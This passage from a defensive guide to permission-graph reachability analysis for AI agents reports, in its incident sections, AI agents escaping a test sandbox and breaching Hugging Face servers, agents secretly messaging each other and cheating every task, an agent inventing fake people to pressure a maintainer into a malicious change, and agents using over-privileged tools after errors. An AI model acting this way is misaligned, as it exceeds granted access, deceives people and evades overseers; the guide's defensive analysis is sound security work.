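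Suppose all 32 steps are equally difficult and independent. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts then succeeds at each step about 96.3% of the time, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. Finishing 60% requires a success rate of about 98.4% per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of complete attacks. At 98.4%, a model would finish a ten-step path about 85% of the time. If each step failed 5% of the time, as Guo and colleagues assume, it would finish all 32 steps only 19% of the time.

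Real steps differ in difficulty, and probably a few are hard while the agent is nearly certain to complete the rest. In that case the number of steps is an even worse measure of how safe a path is, because one step the agent can't complete protects the target better than 30 that it can.

These networks are easier than most real ones. AISI points out that they are small, give the model access at the start, and have no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. The models also exploited software weaknesses, so the results don't reflect permission paths alone. They also don't separate finding a path from using it. Giving the same model an attack graph of the network in half of its attempts would help separate the two.

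Keeping the strongest models from the public only briefly delays public access to similar cyber capabilities. According to a summary by AISI, recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as restricted ones released four to seven months earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

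The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The accounts in Fortune (2026) and CyberScoop make it possible to compare the route with what an ordinary permission graph would hold:

| Stage | What the agents relied on | Would a permission graph contain it? |
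|---|---|---|
| Getting out of OpenAI's test environment | A flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages for other machines | No, because it was a software flaw |
| Setting up a base on the internet | An unsecured service run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | No, because it belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face |
| Running code at Hugging Face | A tampered dataset that one of its machines processed | Only with an arrow from everyone who can submit a dataset to that machine |
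| Taking cloud credentials | Control of a machine that held them | Yes |
| Reaching other systems | The permissions of those credentials | Yes, if the collector read the policies |

No inventory of the test agents' credentials would have led an analyst from OpenAI to Hugging Face's servers. But Hugging Face could have found the later stages in advance by assuming someone had already taken over the machine that processes strangers' data, and searching from there.

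Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal website, relays Hugging Face's account of what happened next. The company's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one secret that contained 136 keys. A search that treated everyone able to read that secret as holding all 136 keys would have given the secret a high priority.

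### Two other cases

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all in tests designed by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A graph built from the machines' actual network settings could have included that connection, but one drawn from the test's design would have left it out. Anthropic later searched its records for similar cases, partly by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, and found no others as severe. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

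AISI's case was different because the agents already had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

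In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It invented several people, who urged the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. Had it worked, the path would have been:

agent → *may propose changes to* → public project → *maintainer approves* → project's code → *runs on* → users' computers

A permission graph would normally stop at the proposal, because the agent had no right to approve it. Harrison and colleagues would remove the maintainer from the model as a reliable subject. The maintainer was reliable here, but AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. An upper bound on what the agent can reach therefore has to include the approval as a step it might obtain.

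The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe the task had no legitimate solution. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely agents are to misbehave in other settings.

### Choosing the stronger tool for ordinary work

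In all these cases, the agents had been told to attack something. An office agent changing a personnel record has no such instruction, but it may still use more authority than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for limiting agents cites a finding that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases.

That result comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which used 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three tools had ordinary permissions and three had stronger ones, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, and can either use the normal personnel software or write directly to the company's database, which skips the usual checks. The study made the first call to an ordinary tool return a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", to test what the model would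 do next.

Yang and colleagues counted a scenario against a model if the model used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one. The share of scenarios counted against a model ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the same scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and counted every use of a stronger tool, including uses after the model had tried all three ordinary ones. Those later uses were also unnecessary, because each ordinary tool worked on the second call.

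| Model | Stronger tool too early, first study | Stronger tool too early, second study | Stronger tool at any point, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

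The last column matters most to a company that wants to know whether an agent will use a powerful permission. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 is the worst model in the table, although it never exceeded 30% on the original measure. The rates also vary between studies. Llama's fell from 55.9% in the first study to 12.9% in the second, where it often ended its own run by calling a tool that didn't exist.

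Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was low partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labeled each of a model's tools with its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10. Early use of stronger tools fell by as much as 19.3 percentage points, but most models still used a stronger tool after trying all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the tasks without a stronger tool, up from 18.8%.

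These experiments show that a temporary error is often enough to make an agent use authority it already has, as the script-tidying agent might if its usual route failed. They don't test whether an agent can find a path, because the list of tools it received included the stronger ones.

### Ten attempts at 30%

An agent may get many chances to use a path. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

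1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 30% per attempt, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds with probability 97%. Even unlikely successes become probable with enough attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

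The last column is the approximate number of agents in the Hugging Face incident.

Attempts by AI agents are seldom independent, though, so the true figure can be lower or higher. One reason it can be lower is that the 30% in the tool experiments is a share of scenarios, and the second study ran every model at a setting where it nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. A model might therefore choose the stronger tool every time in 30% of the scenarios and never in the rest. Picking one scenario at random and repeating it ten times would then give a 30% chance of at least one such choice, while picking ten scenarios at random would give 97%. An agent with a varied workload is closer to the 97% case.

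The tool errors in the experiment also raise the rate. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a stronger one in only 8.1% of scenarios, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 6.1%. At 6.1% per task, the chance of using a stronger tool at least once over ten varied tasks is 47%.

Attempts on one company's network also share its settings, so if the network has no path, they all fail. Suppose a test on many networks gives an average success rate of 30%, because half of the networks have a path that works 60% of the time and the other half have none. The chance that at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen network succeeds is then only about 50%.

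Failure can also make an agent's next attempt more dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35 scenarios. Those counts are 0.9%, at least 2.4% and at least 6.7% of the scenarios still open at each stage. A calculation that applied the 0.9% rate to every attempt would badly underestimate the risk at the later stages.

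Agents can also learn from each other, so the first success in a group can make all the later ones easy. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing how the agents had worked together. The agents had found an unauthorised way to leave each other messages on a shared board. Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July, and that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked on every task in the test. In AISI's incident, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

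The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 97%. An analyst using the formula should treat each different weakness as a separate chance, and assume that once one agent has found a path, every agent that can communicate with it knows the path too.

### Detection

Repeated attempts cost an attacker little if nobody notices them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the agent caught with probability *d*, and otherwise has no effect. If the agent continues until one of the first two happens, it succeeds with probability

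*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* at 1% and no detection, the agent will almost certainly succeed eventually. If *d* is 4%, its chance falls to 20%, even with unlimited attempts. But if *p* is 30%, its chance is 75% even when *d* is 10%.

Today's agents tend to be noisy when they search. According to The Decoder (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over about two and a half days. In AISI's cloud exercise, the more advanced of two monitoring systems flagged repeated attempts to take on credentials, while the other, a basic commercial product, flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event.

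An alarm counts as *d* only if it leads someone to stop the agent in time. AISI ended its test runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July. According to Axios, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident, but those guardrails weren't protecting the research system.

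An agent that doesn't need to search produces less activity that defenders could notice. Any user can read most permissions in an Active Directory domain, and an agent that has read them can follow a path using only requests its permissions allow. Each request may resemble ordinary administration. The range results don't show how often defenders would detect this, because the ranges had no defenders.

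### Defenders' own agents

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites research suggesting that agents will help attackers more than defenders. It proposes that defenders respond by running attacking agents against their own systems to predict what a real attacker would do.

AISI's exercise supports this. For less than £1,000 in tokens, AISI found and fixed a path that could have exposed its researchers' data. A defender can also give an agent the source code and all the policies, let it search without trying to avoid detection, and fix what it finds. But the defender has to find every path, while an attacker needs only one, and then persuade people to give up the permissions involved. Agents make the search cheaper but don't help much with the persuasion.

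An agent's failed search is also weaker evidence that no path exists than a graph search that finds none. The graph search covers every combination of the steps in its model, while the agent may have stopped too early. The two methods complement each other, because the analyst can check the agent's successful paths against the graph, as they would a penetration tester's, add any missing arrows, and search again from every other account.

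### Which paths to fix first

Suppose a search finds three paths from ticket-agent's account to Tier Zero:

| Path | Steps | What could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | It has to reset the password of an administrator who signs in every morning |
| B | 3 | A person has to approve a request |
| C | 7 | Nothing, since every step uses permissions as they stand |

C ranks last by number of steps, and probably also by the expert time needed to find and follow each path. But for an agent that can chain dozens of steps, C is the most urgent, because each step is likely to work and none would obviously alert anyone. The administrator will probably notice A, though perhaps not before the agent has finished. B's success depends on whether the person reads the request carefully.

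A path that only requires waiting, for example until Lee next logs in, should also rank high, because the delay doesn't hinder a program that runs every day.

The Hugging Face case shows that agents can find undiscovered software flaws. Paths that need such a flaw are harder to locate, because a permission graph can't predict where agents will find one. Analysts can still prioritize whatever is reachable from machines that process files or messages from outsiders.

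Difficult paths still count towards the upper bound, and an estimate of difficulty only helps the administrators decide which one to fix this week.

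## Writing the result down and deciding when to repeat the analysis

The person who decides whether to let the agent run will probably never open the graph, and may be given only the sentence "The agent cannot reach payroll." A search that finds no path supports only the narrower claim that the target *t* is not in Reach(*S*, *K*), calculated from data collected on a certain date. The sentence describes *t* loosely and leaves out *S*, *K* and the date, so nobody can check it or work out later what would make it false.

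People who prove things about software are better at recording what a result depends on. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, and its developers have a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* explains separately what they proved, what they assumed and what follows from it, and warns that a proof covers exactly what someone stated, which may not be what they meant. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists assumptions that include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof can check whether the assumptions hold for their own machine.

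### An invoice agent, step by step

This case is fictional and its numbers are invented. A company's invoice agent collects and files suppliers' bills. It has an account in Active Directory, a role in AWS, a delegated grant to read the mail of Priya, who works in accounts payable, and an editor relation on a folder in the document store. The company wants to know whether the agent could gain read access to the payroll folder in the same document store.

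An identity counts in the table if the agent can act as it, and a resource counts if the agent can read or change it. Each mailbox, server, file share, bucket, function, folder or database counts as one resource.

| Step | What the step adds | Identities | Resources | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List credentials and grants | Directory account, cloud role, mail application, document-store account; Priya's mailbox | 4 | 1 | What the agent can open apart from mail |
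| 2. Search the directory | Administrator rights on a server, SCAN-1; two service accounts that logged on to it in the past 30 days; two file shares they use | 6 | 4 | 30 of 400 computers, which didn't respond |
| 3. Check single cloud requests | Two buckets that the role may read and a function that it may edit | 6 | 7 | What editing the function leads to |
| 4. Follow several cloud requests | The function's role, ledger-export, and three buckets that it may read | 7 | 10 | The company's second AWS account |
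| 5. Search the document store | Two folders, neither of them payroll | 7 | 12 | Links between systems |
| 6. Join the systems | Priya's document-store account and five more folders, including payroll | 8 | 17 | Passwords in files; other agents that read what this one writes |
| 7. Look for missing paths | A database account, from a password in a script on SCAN-1, and its database | 9 | 18 | Techniques that the tools don't model |
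| 8. Replace the mail grant and search again | A shared invoice mailbox instead of Priya's | 8 | 13 | The same gaps as after step 7 |

Payroll appears only at step 6. The document store has its own passwords and emails a reset link to anyone who has forgotten theirs. An agent that can read Priya's mail can use such a link to sign in as Priya, who covers for the payroll manager during holidays:

mail application → *may read* → Priya's mailbox → *receives reset links for* → Priya's document-store account → *may view* → payroll folder

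To cut the path, the company withdraws Priya's consent, cancels the refresh token and gives the application access to one shared mailbox, which no service uses for reset links. Priya also changes her document-store password, in case the agent has already used the path. The number of resources the agent can reach falls by only five, because most of its access doesn't depend on Priya's. The company may accept the remaining 13, or decide that an invoice agent doesn't need the three buckets it reaches through ledger-export.

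### The written statement

For this agent, a defensible statement would contain:

- Starting credentials: the directory account, cloud role and document-store account, and the mail application with access to one shared mailbox.
- Date of the data: settings from 2 November 2026, and logins from the 30 days before.
- Systems: Active Directory, the mail service, the document store and one of the company's two AWS accounts.
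- Edge types: those in BloodHound 9.9.0 with data from SharpHound 2.17.1, TAC's templates for AWS, and edges added by hand for reset links and stored passwords. There are none for text that other agents read.
- Assumptions: no domain administrator logs on to SCAN-1, the 30 silent computers add no path, and nobody with access to payroll passes the files on.
- Targets: the payroll folder and Tier Zero.
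- Result: no path to either target. The agent can reach 8 identities and 13 resources.

The analyst should also attach each tool's settings, since some of them change which edges appear, as BloodHound's Citrix option does. If the company has proved an invariant for one of the agent's roles, the statement should include that invariant.

A reader can dispute any line of this record. For example, BloodHound added ESC11 and ESC16 on 16 November, and anyone who compares version numbers can see that the search for Tier Zero didn't include them. If the record had said only "The agent cannot reach payroll", a reader could not have seen that the search was out of date.

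### How fast a result ages

Logins change within hours. According to older BloodHound documentation, one scan may catch only 5 to 15% of a network's sessions, and when a search finds no path, missing session data is the reason nine times out of ten. That is a rule of thumb for testers rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to distrust a finding of no path that rests on a single scan. SpecterOps suggests collecting sessions and local group memberships about every seven hours, so that the runs fall at different times of day.

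Frequent collection doesn't help if the program then discards the data. By default, the commercial edition of BloodHound deletes a session edge three days after it last detected the login, according to SpecterOps. If a domain administrator logs on to SCAN-1 for an hour every Monday, the path disappears on Thursday and a search on Friday won't find it. The analyst can lengthen the period in BloodHound's settings.

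Past logins are a good but incomplete guide to future ones. Ngo analysed real login data from 270 users and 338 computers, which had already appeared in *Catch Me if You Can* (2023). The data contains 14,249 sessions but only 1,015 different user-computer pairs, so each pair appears about 14 times on average. But new pairs kept appearing until the end of the data, and each one can open a path.

A path can also consist of steps that never exist at the same time, which *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) calls a temporal path. Suppose a backup account logs on to SCAN-1 on Monday, and Lee, the domain administrator, logs on to the backup server on Thursday. No snapshot contains both logins, but an agent that copied the backup account's credentials on Monday can still use them on Thursday. Merging a week of snapshots reveals the path, though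 it may also create paths whose logins happened in the wrong order.

Group memberships and permissions usually change over weeks, and SpecterOps considers daily collection sufficient for them. However, an object that an administrator has deleted can stay in the graph for 187 days by default, 180 of them in Active Directory's recycle bin.

Cloud analysis results can lag behind configuration changes. AWS usually analyses a changed resource policy for outside access within about 30 minutes, but a change to an organisation-wide resource control policy waits for the next periodic scan, up to 24 hours later. AWS's *Manage an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* gives the same 24-hour limit for changes to the list of monitored resources, so an analyst who sees no findings a few hours after adding the payroll bucket may be checking too early. Microsoft rebuilds its security graph every four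 hours in supported products. According to a December 2024 copy of Microsoft's documentation, new data can take up to 72 hours to arrive in its exposure graph, and the service keeps only the latest snapshot. An analyst who may have to justify a result later should therefore keep a copy of the data.

Edge types change with each published technique and many software releases. SpecterOps lists 27 BloodHound releases between 22 January and 19 November 2026, about one every 12 days, though many of them added no edges. A release can change the answer even if the data stays the same. In version 8.2.0, SpecterOps (2025) made the rights to manage a certificate server and to approve its requests traversable, so path searches began to follow them.

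Some results were wrong from the start because of faults in the tools. The collector released with version 8.2.0 fixed a fault in reading the permissions on domain objects, where Active Directory stores the rights to copy password data from a domain controller. In May 2026, SpecterOps fixed another fault that had kept BloodHound from drawing the expected edges for people who can add an owner to objects in Microsoft's cloud. An analyst who recorded the version numbers can look up such fixes later and tell which old results they affect.

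### When to run it again

One way to keep the analysis current is to collect data continuously. The free edition of BloodHound relies on manual collection and suits time-limited projects, according to SpecterOps' *BloodHound Community Edition*, while the commercial edition collects on a schedule. The computing time is modest. SpecterOps' *SharpHound Collection FAQ* reports that a scan and upload takes 45 minutes for 15,000 users and groups and 4,000 computers, and three hours for more than 500,000 computers.

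Scheduled collection won't notice a new token on the agent's machine or a new sharing rule in the document store's code. A person has to look for those, so it helps to agree in advance which events call for a new analysis:

| Event | Where to start again |
|---|---|
| Someone gives the agent a new group, role, folder or mailbox | The search of that system, then the joined graph |
| The agent gets a new tool, a persistent memory or a subagent | The list of starting credentials |
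| An administrator changes a policy, a trust policy or a permission ceiling | The cloud checks |
| The company connects two systems | The joined graph |
| A new tool version or a newly published technique appears | Collection, with the updated collector |
| An incident or a penetration test uses a step that the graph lacks | The edge types, then a search from every agent |

Software can detect some of these changes. The product described in Forcepoint's *AWS IAM* scans again when someone creates a user, group or role, or attaches or detaches a policy.

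*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists more changes that can make an agent's authority inappropriate, including a new model or prompt. Neither changes what the agent's credentials permit, so the search result remains valid unless the analyst relied on the old model or prompt to rule out a path. Zhang and Zhang propose deciding at the time of the grant which changes will leave it valid, under a fixed ceiling on the agent's effects. A reachability statement could likewise list the changes that leave it valid.

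Access can also outlive its purpose without any event. In 44 of the 695 cases of failure between people and agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a permission granted for one purpose gradually extended to others with no further grant. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found almost no mechanisms that let an agent's permissions expire or revoke them as circumstances change.

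The statement therefore also needs an expiry date, which should depend on the assumption most likely to fail first. For the invoice agent, that is the assumption about SCAN-1, which fails if a domain administrator logs in there even once. If the company barred domain administrators from logging in to SCAN-1, the result would depend on a setting that the next collection can check, and the expiry date could reasonably be later.

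Each repeat of the analysis produces another version of the evidence to manage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, can pile up faster than people can process it. For reachability, reviewers can spend most of their time on the differences between two runs, such as a newly reachable identity.

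### Questions about someone else's clean result

A reviewer who receives a clean result from a supplier or another department usually can't repeat the search, but can ask about it:

| Question | Answer that should raise doubt |
|---|---|
| Which credentials did you start from? | "The agent's account", with no mention of grants, tool servers or cloud roles |
| Did you search for what the agent could gain, or only what it has? | "We reviewed its permissions" |
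| When did you collect the data, and over what period did you count logins? | A single date |
| How many computers returned their sessions and local groups? | "The scan finished without errors" |
| What could the collecting account read? | "Everything", with no list of subscriptions, accounts or regions |
| Which versions did you use? | "The latest", or a new program with an old collector |
| Which of the company's systems are missing from the graph? | "None" |
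| What did you do with timeouts, unknown results and conditions the tool couldn't read? | "We left them out" |
| Which targets did you test? | "Domain Admins" |
| Did you plant a path, and did the search find it? | "We didn't need to, because the tool is widely used" |

A supplier can answer the question about computers with a percentage, because BloodHound charts the share of active computers that returned data on local groups and sessions. SpecterOps says that figures below 100% are common. A supplier with no figure may not know that the chart exists, but one who reports 83% and can name the missing servers has probably checked it.

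The question about regions matters for AWS because an external analyzer reads only the policies on resources in the region where the customer created the analyzer. A company with buckets in Frankfurt and Ohio but an analyzer only in Frankfurt would get no findings for the Ohio buckets, even if outsiders could read them.
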